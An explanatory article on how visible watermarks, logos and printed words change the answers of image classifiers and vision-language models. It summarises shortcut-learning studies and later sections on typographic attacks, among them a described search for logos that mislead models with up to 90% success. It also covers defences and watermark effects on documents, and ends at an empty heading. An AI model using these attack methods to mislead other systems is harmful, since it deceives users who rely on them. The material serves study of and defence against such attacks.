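# How visible watermarks, labels and annotations affect what AI models see

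## What the marks are and how AI models read them

People mark images, videos and documents to tell other people who owns a photograph, which program made a video, or where to look on a scan. AI models now process much of the same material. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text, receives a mark together with the rest of the picture, and the mark can change its answer. In *VideoASMR-Bench*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a video from OpenAI's generator Sora 2, with the Sora logo in the frame. The model pointed to the logo and judged the video fake. After they removed the logo, the model wrongly judged the same video real.

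The logo was accurate here, and the model did better with it. In other cases a mark is irrelevant to the question, or a forger has added it. So whether a mark helps or harms depends on its content, its accuracy and the question the model has to answer.

### Kinds of marks

It is more useful to sort marks by the claims they carry and where they appear than by the term "watermark", which has several meanings. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 legal and policy documents from the United States and the European Union. Some used the word for only hidden signals, some for both hidden and visible signals, and some for every method of tracing content.

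| Claim | Example | Usual place |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership: who holds the rights | A photo agency's name across a picture | Pixels, sometimes metadata |
| Origin: where the content came from or what made it | The Sora logo, an "AI-generated" label | Pixels, metadata or interface |
| Authenticity: the content is genuine or unaltered | An official stamp on a certificate, a signed record in a photo file | Pixels for the stamp, metadata for the record |
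| Endorsement: someone vouches for the quality | A "best seller" badge on a product | Interface |
| Location of interest: look here | A circle around a spot on a medical scan | Pixels |

A provenance mark is any sign that shows where content came from, who made it or whether AI was involved. The most familiar kind is the visible watermark, a logo or text drawn into the image. Meta puts one on the photorealistic images it generates, and Snapchat adds a small ghost icon to its AI images, as Fábrega and colleagues note.

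A mark can be in an image's pixels, in the file's metadata or in the interface that displays the image. Marks in the pixels are part of the picture. They include overlays, which are drawn on top of an existing image, and invisible watermarks such as Google's SynthID, which only a matching detector can read. Metadata is information that the file stores beside the picture, such as the date or the camera model. It can also include Content Credentials, which are cryptographically signed records of a file's origin and edits. The interface is whatever an app or web page displays around the image. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) describes one example, in which an Android user holds a finger on a photo and taps "Info" to find a panel headed "How this was made".

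Marks can move between these places. A screenshot of a web page turns an interface badge into pixels and drops the original file's metadata. An AI agent that shops from screenshots therefore gets a "best seller" badge as part of a picture.

Statistical watermarks in AI-written text differ from visible marks because they alter what the generating model writes, shifting its choice of words so that a detector can find the pattern.

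### From pixels to an answer

Before a VLM processes an image, software shrinks the image if it is too large and cuts it into small squares called patches. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for its Claude models, gives the patch size as 28 by 28 pixels. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels therefore needs 36 patches in each direction, or 1,296 in all. A logo of 140 by 56 pixels, lined up with the patch grid, would fill ten of them. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for many of its models, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives 1,024 patches.

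The shrinking matters for small marks, such as the fine print on a label. Claude models older than version 4.7 receive a video frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 1,456 by 819. OpenAI's "low" detail setting shrinks images more. For GPT-6 Astra, it fits the whole image inside 512 by 512 pixels.

Next, a neural network called a vision encoder turns each patch into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what the patch contains. Some models then merge neighbouring embeddings to save computation. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's open model Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, which makes 4,096 embeddings. The model then averages these in blocks of four by four, leaving 256. Each remaining embedding covers a square 56 pixels wide, so a small logo shares its embedding with whatever is around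 it.

A further component, the projector, converts the image embeddings into the format that the language model uses for words. The results are visual tokens (a token is the unit that a language model works on, usually a word or part of one). The model then joins the visual tokens and the text tokens into one sequence, which *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes as

X = [ṽ₁, …, ṽₙ, t₁, …, tₘ]

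where each ṽ comes from the image and each t from the user's text.

Inside the language model, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens. For each token i the model computes a query vector qᵢ, and for each token j a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. In the standard form of attention, the weight that token i gives to token j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over all the tokens that token i can draw on, normally itself and those before it. Token i then receives the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. When a user uploads a video frame and asks whether it is real, the tokens of the question draw on the tokens of the image. If the logo's keys match the question's queries well, the logo gets a large weight despite its small area, and its ten patches can outweigh the other 1,286.

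In the usual kind of VLM, visual and text tokens pass through the same processing block at every layer, according to *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). A logo or printed word goes through the same encoder, projector and layers as the street or face it covers. Nothing in the architecture separates an overlay from the scene behind it, though training may still teach a model to treat overlays differently.

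In June 2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Images and vision* listed "No watermarks or logos" among its requirements for input images, without giving a reason. By October, the guide no longer included this line.

### Why pixels are not enough to check a signature

To check a digital signature, software needs the signed data, the signature and the signer's public key. A VLM normally has none of these. Anthropic states that Claude receives no metadata from images, and OpenAI states that its models don't process metadata or original file names, so a signed record stored in an image's metadata doesn't reach these models.

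Even if a model received a picture's Content Credentials record, the check could fail because the picture may have changed on the way. Google warns its cloud customers that any edit with a tool outside the Content Credentials standard counts as tampering and makes the check fail. Ordinary resizing with such a tool would be enough. A model can see a badge in the picture that reads "verified", but anyone can draw one.

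Companies get round this with separate software. A user of the Gemini app can upload a file and ask whether it is AI-generated. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a tool then looks for SynthID and Content Credentials, and Gemini bases its reply on the result. OpenAI offers a web page that looks for both kinds of signal in files from its own products. In these systems ordinary software does the checking, and a chatbot at most passes on the result instead of giving its own opinion of the picture.

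### Shortcuts

Models come to depend on marks in large part because of how they are trained. A shortcut is a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines shortcuts more formally. In a task, a model must predict a target from a set of input features, only some of which are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious, and a shortcut appears when the model bases its decision on such a correlation.

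The survey's running example is a model that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Suppose every waterbird picture in the training set carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. The model can score perfectly by detecting the signature, but it will probably label a signed photograph of a landbird as a waterbird. An older name for this is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's face.

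Training does little to stop a model from relying on a logo instead of the bird. The model gets pictures and labels, which don't specify what makes a bird a waterbird. Models tend to learn simple cues over complicated ones, and clean cues over noisy ones. A logo is a very clean cue because it has the same shape and colours every time, while birds differ in pose, light and distance.

Which features are relevant depends on the task. A provenance mark such as a generator's logo is relevant to finding out where a video came from. But it spoils a test of whether a detector can spot unnatural motion, because the detector can use the logo as a shortcut.

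### The paired test

Ordinary accuracy figures cannot expose a shortcut if the mark and the right answer always appear together in the test as well. A paired test separates them. The experimenter shows a model the same item with and without the mark and keeps the question and everything else fixed. Then

effect of the mark = accuracy with the mark − accuracy without the mark

The result is in percentage points (pp), the plain difference between two percentages.

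Suppose a model judges whether 100 AI-generated videos are real or fake. It gets 80 right with the generator's logo and 60 right without it, a net effect of +20 pp. More than 20 answers may have changed: if the model got 25 videos right only with the logo and 5 right only without it, 30 changed. Now suppose that adding the logo to 100 real videos lowers accuracy from 90% to 70%, an effect of −20 pp. If we pool all 200 videos, accuracy is 75% both with and without the logo, so the effect appears to be zero even though the logo pushed the model towards "fake" in both sets.

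This is why a careful study reports erasure (removing a mark from content that should carry it) separately from spoofing (adding a mark to content that should not carry it). *RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) does this for detectors of AI-generated video. Its erasure figures give the change after the mark is removed, so the effect of the mark itself has the opposite sign. For example, a fall of 6 percentage points after removal means the mark had an effect of +6 points.

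Removing a logo also means painting over the area it covered, which may leave traces that affect the model's answer. As a control, *RobustSora* used the same repair tool on an unmarked patch of equal size. This changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. The paper also used a paired bootstrap to check whether its results could be due to the choice of videos. In this method, a computer redraws the set of test videos at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference in accuracy each time. If the difference rarely reaches zero, chance is a poor explanation for it.

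### Hiding, distracting and serving as evidence

A paired test can establish that a mark changes answers. It does not establish how, and there are at least three ways.

The mark may hide content. If a stamp covers the total on an invoice, neither the model nor a person can read the total.

A mark may distract a model by disrupting how it processes content that remains fully visible. Attention weights add up to one, so if a user asks the model to count the people in a photo, any weight on a bright logo in the sky is unavailable for the people below it. Attention weights don't fully explain a model's answers, but they show how an irrelevant mark could make those answers less accurate.

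The model may instead use the mark as evidence, so that the mark's meaning affects the answer, as happened with Gemini and the Sora logo.

Control marks help to tell these apart. A blank rectangle of the same size in the same place hides just as much but has no message. Moving the mark to an empty margin preserves its meaning without hiding any content. Replacing "AI-generated" with a neutral phrase in the same type and colour removes the claim while keeping the look. If the effect then disappears, the model was probably using the claim as evidence. Real marks often work in more than one way at once, and an experiment without such controls cannot measure how much each way contributes.

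AI models are sometimes right to use a mark as evidence. In *AI Fools Itself*, a study for the news-rating company NewsGuard, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three chatbots on the same 20 Sora videos with and without the logo. ChatGPT failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 7.5% of tests with the logo and 92.5% without it, so the logo raised its identification rate by 85 percentage points. In most of the tests with the logo, the chatbots correctly cited it as evidence. Anthropic warns that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated, and for such a model a genuine logo may be the best cue available.

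A mark is informative to the extent that it is more likely to appear on content it correctly describes than on other content. Spoofing makes a mark's presence less informative, and erasure makes its absence less informative. Free tools can already remove the Sora logo (NewsGuard used one), so a missing logo is very weak evidence that a video is real.

The model also has to identify what the mark stands for. NewsGuard asked xAI's chatbot Grok about a fabricated video of Pakistan sending fighter jets to Iran. The Sora logo was visible, but Grok answered that the clip appeared to come from "Sora News", a broadcaster that does not exist.

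## Copyright watermarks, logos and printed words in web photographs

Image classifiers have learned to treat a website's copyright tag in the corner of a photograph as evidence of which animal the photograph shows. Unlike the Sora logo, which is real evidence of where a video came from, the tag is no evidence of what the animal is. Classifiers have learned to use sellers' watermarks, company logos and ordinary printed words in the same way.

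### The horse tag in PASCAL VOC

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. It contains 9,963 photographs covering 20 classes, such as horse, car and boat. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers for these classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures edges in many small areas of a picture, summarises the measurements statistically and turns the summary into a score for each class. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL VOC.

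The Fisher vector classifier and the network appeared equally good at recognizing horses, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6% respectively. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks true horse photographs above all others.

To see what the scores rested on, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the classifier's output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then the layer below that, until every pixel has a share. Each unit passes its share down in proportion to what it received from below:

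Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the share that unit j holds, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit holds a share of 10, and two units below contributed 3 and 1 to it, their shares are 7.5 and 2.5. The pixels' shares add up to the original score, and colouring each pixel by its share gives a heatmap.

The network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider, but on some photographs the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was brightest on a small line of text in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, all from the same horse-themed picture site. Because the tag appeared in both the training and test photographs, relying on it raised the test score. PASCAL VOC had been a standard benchmark for several years by then, and apparently nobody had noticed the tags.

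Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps by eye, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote software to sort them. It shrinks each heatmap to a 20 by 20 grid, links it to the heatmaps most like it, and identifies groups with many links inside them and few to other heatmaps. The number of groups comes from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Each completely separate group produces one eigenvalue of zero. In real data, several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump suggest distinct groups.

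For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse heatmaps fell into four groups:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in an upright photograph
- a source tag in a wide photograph
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

So two of the classifier's four ways of finding a horse depended on the tag. When the researchers clustered the photographs directly, these groups did not stand out, because the tag covers very few pixels.

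A heatmap only suggests a cause, so the researchers also edited the pictures. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse in a photograph after the tag was cut out, and it classified a picture of a sports car in a meadow as a horse after the tag was pasted in. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output. The edits covered only a handful of pictures, but a comparison across the horse class gave consistent results. The Fisher vector classifier recognised considerably more of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the network recognised about as many of each.

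The difference between the two probably comes from both design and data. The Fisher vector classifier divides a picture into areas and describes each one separately, so a mark that always appears in the same corner is easy to pick out. PASCAL VOC is also small, and the network had the advantage of earlier training on ImageNet, which has its own classes for zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses). But the network also learned a shortcut. Before training, software had made every photograph square by repeating the pixels at its edges. This usually added strips of plain blue sky to photographs of aeroplanes, and the network used the strips to recognise aeroplanes.

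A heatmap shows where the evidence is in an image but not what it is. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) therefore split one heatmap into several, each for a different visual pattern inside the network. When a network answers "basketball", for example, they separate the evidence into the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. They also use the method to find and remove Clever Hans effects, since a user can switch off one unwanted pattern without changing the others.

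### Chinese watermarks in ImageNet

The horse tag affected one class in a small dataset. ImageNet matters more because developers often adapt networks trained on it to other tasks. Many photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class have Chinese-character watermarks, and networks learned to associate the watermarks with the class.

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, asked how many other classes the watermarks affect. They took 998 ImageNet pictures without Chinese watermarks and made four marked copies of each, one with Chinese characters, one with Latin letters, one with Hindi characters and one with digits. Each copy had seven random symbols at a random place. They ran the marked and unmarked pictures through 20 widely used networks, from AlexNet to vision transformers, and recorded each network's outputs for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

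For each output they calculated the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen marked picture gets a higher value than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the output doesn't respond to watermarks. At 1 the output is always higher for marked pictures, and at 0 it is always lower, which is just as informative. So they measured sensitivity as

d = max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

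Chinese watermarks had far stronger effects than the other three. The outputs that responded to them included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no natural connection with Chinese writing. The outputs that responded most to Latin letters or digits included "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable clue. Nearly every network had some outputs sensitive to Chinese watermarks, and GoogLeNet had the most, with 285 of its 1,000.

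An output can be sensitive to watermarks without causing wrong answers. The score for "broom" could rise a little on every watermarked picture and still never be the highest of the 1,000 scores. For the effect on accuracy, Bykov and colleagues cite an average drop of 10.6% when transparent Chinese watermarks are added to ImageNet's validation pictures.

That figure originally comes from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the watermarked test set, ImageNet-W. The paper reports a "26.7% drop" in accuracy for ResNet-50, a popular network, from 76.1% to 49.4%. That drop is in percentage points, so the average of 10.6 most likely is too. The watermark, which a person would ignore, reduced the number of ResNet-50's correct answers by about 35%.

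Networks adapted from ImageNet models can inherit a sensitivity to watermarks, but Bykov and colleagues found a way to reduce it. They used the network DenseNet-161 as a fixed first stage, which turns a picture into a list of features, and trained only a new final layer for a different set of 256 classes. When they discarded the 0.5% of features most sensitive to Chinese watermarks, the new outputs depended on the watermarks much less. They could discard up to 10% of the features without significantly reducing accuracy.

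This works because the researchers knew which mark to look for. In "A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma", Li and colleagues found that training methods that reduce a model's reliance on one shortcut tend to increase its reliance on others. They propose a method called Last Layer Ensemble, which deals with several shortcuts together.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) examines a newer kind of repair, in which a generative model edits training pictures, for example by removing a watermark, and leaves their labels unchanged. Any collection of such edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data, and an algorithm can't find the rest from the training data alone. Somebody has to specify which cues will still predict the label in other data.

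### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

ImageNet's labels come from a fixed list of classes. From about 2021, developers increasingly trained on pictures from the web with whatever captions came with them. The most influential model of this kind is OpenAI's CLIP, which has served as the vision encoder in many VLMs. CLIP turns a picture into a vector u and a caption into a vector v, and scores how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them:

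s = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In training, the model gets thousands of pictures and their captions at a time and has to score each picture higher with its own caption than with the others. Suppose one picture shows a mug with "World's Best Dad" printed on it, and the caption is "World's Best Dad mug". The model can find the right caption by reading the printed words, without learning what a mug looks like. Reading is also more reliable than recognizing the mug, because hardly any other caption contains those words.

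*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) reports how often captions repeat words visible in their pictures in LAION-2B, a public collection of almost two billion web pictures. Text-recognition software found writing in 54.6% of the pictures. A third of all pictures shared at least one word with their captions. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the pictures, or 30% when near matches were counted to allow for misreadings by the software.

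The way LAION-2B was filtered probably made this worse. Its makers kept only image-caption pairs that OpenAI's original CLIP scored at 0.28 or higher. To see whether this filter favoured visible text, Lin and colleagues painted over the writing in the pictures and scored them again with the same captions, and the average fell from 0.336 to 0.297. As a control, they painted over areas shaped like the text in other pictures, and the average fell only to 0.326. CLIP therefore gave higher scores to pictures that contained their captions' words, and the filter passed this bias on to models later trained on the collection.

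They then trained small CLIP models from scratch on different subsets of LAION-2B. The table shows how accurately one design, ViT-B, classified ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet.

| Training pairs | Selection | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Random | 31.4% |
| 12 million | No text in the picture | 37.0% |
| 12 million | Text in every picture | 12.9% |
| 3 million | Random | 13.1% |
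| 3 million | Text in every picture, none of it in the caption | 13.2% |
| 3 million | Every caption word visible in the picture | 1.3% |

The last three rows are the most informative. Text in the pictures did no harm as long as the captions didn't repeat it. When the captions contained nothing but visible words, the model learned almost nothing about what objects look like. (Those captions also tend to be shorter, which may explain part of the gap.)

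One fix is to remove pictures with text from the training data, but people also want models that can read. Lin and colleagues trained another model, BLIP, on three million image-caption pairs and asked it questions about photographs. When every training picture contained text, it got 19.1% of questions about writing right, compared with 13.7% when none did. On ordinary questions about photographs, it got 68.9% right with text in the training pictures and 71.2% without. They also trained a full CLIP model on 107 million pairs whose pictures had no detectable text. It responded much less to printed words than OpenAI's CLIP did, but it averaged 44.3% over 38 tasks, compared with 52.5% for OpenAI's model. OpenAI's model had learned from about four times as many pairs, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the missing text.

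### When a written word competes with an object

A model that has learned to rely on text in images instead of the objects shown is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone places words in a scene to make the model answer according to them. Researchers have known about these attacks since 2021. The largest test with real photographs is *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025). Nine people photographed household objects, shop goods and traffic scenes, each with an unrelated word on a sticky note beside the object, such as "taxi" next to a clock. The resulting 1,162 photographs include 660 kinds of object and 206 different words or phrases.

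For each picture, the researchers made a second version in which they painted over the word in the colour of the note. The note stays in place and hides the same amount in both versions, so only the word differs. In a third version, they put the word back digitally in a plain typeface.

In one test, 99 CLIP-type models scored two descriptions of each picture, one naming the object and the other naming a word handwritten or digitally added in the scene. The description with the higher score counted as the model's answer. Accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower with the handwritten word than without it, and 36 points lower with the digital one. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of printed stickers that mislead household robots, gives the 26-point drop as "26%".

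Westerhoff and colleagues gave VLMs the same choice in a written question with two options. Here are some of the results for both types of model.

| Model | Accuracy, word painted over | Accuracy, word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (trained on LAION-2B) | 98.5% | 74.7% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
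| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's CLIP model scored 33.9% when choosing between the object and the written word, so it chose the word about two times in three. Guessing would score 50%. The test favours the attacker because the written word is always one of the two options. An open question allows many more correct answers, and some more wrong ones.

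Training data made a large difference. One model design, ViT-B/16, kept 88.7% accuracy under attack after training on an unfiltered web collection, but only 71.2% after training on the part that an OpenAI CLIP model had scored highly. We would expect this from the work on captions, since such a filter is more likely to keep pictures that contain their captions' words. Models with smaller patches also tended to do worse, perhaps because a finer grid makes handwriting easier to read. Larger notes lowered accuracy more than smaller ones.

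The size of a CLIP-type model did not clearly affect its resistance to the attack, but VLMs with larger language models generally resisted it better. All the LLaVA models use the same vision encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336, yet the version with 34 billion parameters resisted far better than the one with 13 billion. A stronger language model seems able to recognise the word as writing on a note and ignore it. Exceptions include a Llama 3.2 model with 90 billion parameters, which scored only 71.0%. GPT-4o lost about 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 about 8, but both are old models, so their results are weak evidence about their successors.

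### Logos and near-miss words

Putting a sticky note with the wrong answer in a picture is a fairly crude attack, and a defender could look for it by comparing the words in the picture with the possible answers. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) asked whether marks that don't name an answer can also mislead a model. Web pictures are full of brand names and logos, so models may have linked some of them to unrelated things.

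There is no way to guess which logo a model associates with, say, old age. The researchers therefore searched for harmful marks in four steps:

1. They collected about 87,000 marks from CC12M, a public set of web pictures with captions. They sorted these into plain text, graphics with text and graphics without text, and threw out any text that exactly matched an answer in their tests.
2. They pasted each mark at a random place onto pictures from the wrong classes. For the target "senior", for example, these were pictures of younger people. Ten pictures per class were enough.
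3. They ranked the marks by how often the model then gave the target answer, and kept the best.
4. They tried the best marks in different positions. The top edge of the picture, especially its middle, worked best.

The marks were a tenth of the size of the picture. The targets came from five tasks: identifying a person's gender, a person's age, whether someone is smiling, an aircraft's model, and the country where a photograph was taken.

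To exclude errors caused by the mark merely covering part of a picture, Qraitem and colleagues blanked out the area where the mark would go and dropped every picture the model then got wrong. For the remaining pictures, an attack counted as a success if the model gave the target answer with the mark in place. They measured success on pictures they hadn't used in the search.

Single marks succeeded in up to 90% of cases, and combinations of text and graphics in nearly 100%. Plain text worked best, then graphics with text, then graphics alone. CLIP was the most vulnerable, while LLaVA and SigLIP, a CLIP-like model with a different training objective, did moderately better. Training on DataComp, a more carefully filtered dataset, helped only slightly.

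The high figures are maxima from a search through 87,000 candidates for the most harmful ones. An ordinary logo in a holiday photograph will usually do much less harm. Some of the plain text that the researchers call "unrelated" is a misspelling of the target that an exact-match filter lets through, such as "senors" for "senior" and "J^P^N" for "Japan". The graphics without text are better evidence for the new claim, although they had the weakest effect. Brown logos and animal symbols pushed models towards "brown hair", red-and-white designs towards "Japan", and medical symbols towards "senior".

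An attacker doesn't need access to the target model, because marks found with one model kept up to 90% of their effectiveness on another. The loss was largest when the second model was SigLIP. These results suggest that the associations come largely from the web data these models share.

Qraitem and colleagues found that larger vision encoders are more vulnerable to text, which they attribute to better reading, but Westerhoff and colleagues found no link with size in the SCAM study. SCAM is the better guide here, at least for handwritten words, because it compares 99 models, while Qraitem and colleagues compared only three sizes.

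Qraitem and colleagues defend against these attacks by having the mark described in words. For CLIP-type models, separate software detects text and logos and adds a description of them to each candidate caption, so that "a photo of a dog" might become "a photo of a dog with 'cat' written on it". They instead ask LLaVA to describe any text or graphics in the picture as part of its answer. The defence lowered attack success rates by up to 15% relative to ordinary prompts. It helped least against graphics without text, which are harder to describe.

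### Switching off the parts that read

Another approach is to find and disable the components of the vision encoder that carry information about written words. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) do this without further training in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. They target attention heads, the attention operations that run side by side in each layer of the encoder and can each specialise in a different kind of information.

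They first paste words onto 1,280 ImageNet pictures, so that they know which patches contain text. Then they examine the heads in the last fifth of the encoder's layers. For each head they draw many random directions u in the space of its outputs, in the hope that some of them line up with something the head responds to. If Vⱼ is the strength of direction u in patch j, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention that token i gives to patch j, then token i receives the total

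Fᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Vⱼ

How much Fᵢ would change with a little more attention to patch j follows from calculus. Writing sᵢⱼ for the attention score before the weights are made to add up to one,

∂Fᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ (Vⱼ − Fᵢ)

This value is large when the token already attends to the patch and the patch has more of u than the token receives on average. The researchers average the positive values over the patches with text to get T, and over the remaining patches to get B. The head's score is T / (T + B), averaged over directions and pictures. A head that responds equally to text and non-text patches scores about 0.5. Heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average count as reading heads. The encoder ViT-H/14 had 15 of them, and the search took 24 seconds on one graphics processor.

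CLIP's encoder has an extra token, the class token, that collects information from the patches and becomes the vector for the whole picture. Liu and colleagues force this token to attend only to itself in the reading heads, so it receives nothing from the patches through those heads.

On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words, the accuracy of ViT-H/14 rose from 53.4% to 76.2%, and the share of pictures for which it chose the written word fell from 42.0% to 14.4%. Four other CLIP encoders gained between 12 and 19 points on the same photographs. On pictures without misleading words, accuracy fell by less than one point, according to the researchers.

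The new method was somewhat more accurate than earlier defences on RTA-100, averaging 71.7% over the five encoders. Defense-Prefix, which trains an addition to the text prompt, averaged 63.6%. Dyslexify, which also silences heads but picks them by trial and error, averaged 67.0% with the same small sample of pictures and 68.5% with the much larger labelled set its developers used. Part of the new method's advantage is therefore that it needs less data.

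The results for complete VLMs are much weaker. Liu and colleagues applied the method to the encoders of seven open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, then tested the models on RIO-Bench, a set of questions about pictures with misleading text. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 70.1% to 71.7%, and Gemma3-4B from 44.4% to 46.1%. InternVL3.5-14B gained 0.01 points. No model gained more than 1.73 points, though the paper's abstract calls the gains on VLMs substantial.

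One likely reason is that many VLMs have no class token to protect. Their language model gets the tokens of all the patches, and the word can reach it through heads that remain active. The researchers also had to use a cruder method for these models, replacing the whole output of a reading head with zeros. In SCAM, Westerhoff and colleagues gave LLaVA a vision encoder that had resisted the attack better on its own, but LLaVA showed no clear gain in robustness and its overall performance fell. A defence that works for an encoder seems able to lose most of its value once the encoder feeds a language model.

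Silencing a fixed set of heads also applies the same defence to every question, although a printed word that distracts from one question can be the answer to another. On RIO-Bench pictures without an attack, this did little harm, changing scores by −0.3 to +0.6 points. *QuISE* (2026) instead adapts the defence to the question by editing only content irrelevant to it.

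## Watermarks and stamps on documents

A watermark on a document usually doesn't contain an answer, unlike the sticky notes in the SCAM photographs, which had a wrong answer written on them. The word "CONFIDENTIAL" across an invoice is irrelevant to the total, and a person ignores it. Some VLMs ignore watermarks almost as easily, but others answer noticeably fewer questions correctly.

### How much accuracy a watermark costs

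Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?*, added semi-transparent black marks to 100 images of text pages, charts and tables. They placed the marks in three ways, including gathered in the middle and scattered over the page. Each mark was the word "MARK", the symbols "###" or a plain mask without characters. Four VLMs answered multiple-choice questions about the images with and without the marks. Some questions had several correct options.

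The study reports its results as a performance drop rate (PDR), the share of a model's accuracy that the marks take away:

PDR = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

Here A₀ is the accuracy on clean pages and A₁ the accuracy on marked ones. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly on clean pages and 32 on marked pages, it has lost 18 percentage points and its PDR is 18/50, or 36%. A model that goes from 75 to 48 also has a PDR of 36%, but it has lost 27 points. Xu and colleagues report the drop rates without the accuracies, so a reader can't tell how many points each model lost.

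The 36% performance drop cited in the paper's abstract is InternVL-2.5's result on chart questions with several correct options and scattered marks. An appendix table lists some larger drops, but Qwen2.5-VL lost almost nothing on text pages and tables. Scattered marks generally did more harm than centralized ones.

The large figures need some caution. Questions with several correct options are probably harder, so models start with a lower accuracy (A₀), which inflates the PDR. Losing 5 correct answers is a 25% drop from 20 but only about a 6% drop from 80. The sample is also small, and the paper has no error bars. If a model starts with 15 correct answers on a question type, each one it loses adds almost 7 percentage points to the PDR.

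The effects were smaller in a much larger test. In *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) repeated the word "confidential" diagonally over 1,285 pages from DocVQA, a standard set of questions about scanned documents. The letters were black at 30% opacity and covered about 8% of each page. The table shows how often two models' answers to the 5,349 questions exactly matched the reference answers, and the PDR calculated from those figures.

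| Model | Clean pages | With "confidential" | Fall | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 82.7% | 3.8 pp | 4.4% |
| InternVL2.5, 8 billion parameters | 85.4% | 77.3% | 8.0 pp | 9.4% |

Fifteen volunteers judged all the original text readable in 98.4% of their ratings of pages with the same watermark, compared with 99.2% for clean pages.

The paper mainly studies an attack and used these pages only as a control. An attacker who can inspect a model's vision encoder can adjust the pixels inside the letters until the model fails on nearly every question, while people can still read the page. An ordinary watermark does far less harm, but InternVL again lost about twice as much as Qwen, which supports the ranking in the smaller study. On a subset of 200 pages, an older LLaVA 1.6 model gave wrong or missing answers to 24% of the questions it had answered correctly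 without the watermark.

Charts were the worst affected in Xu and colleagues' tests, and other kinds of image damage also affect charts badly. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) applied blur, distortion, colour shifts and artificial snow to 812 images and tested 18 systems, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the worst condition for each system, accuracy fell on average to 83% of its clean level on documents, receipts and other ordinary text, and to 68% on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. A reader can often guess a damaged word from the words around it, but cannot recover the height of a bar or the column of a number this way.

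Both watermark studies used models that are about two years old, and newer ones may well do better. The nearest recent comparison is *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), which tested 58 models on clean, digitally degraded, and photographed or reshared copies of the same 1,475 pages. Recent models still did worse on the photographed or reshared copies than on the clean ones. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 83.0 to 75.3 out of 100, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's fell from 80.0 to 75.7. The paper's list of damage types includes photocopying, ageing and bad lighting but not watermarks, so we can't infer a current drop rate for watermarks from these scores.

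### Does the meaning of the watermark matter?

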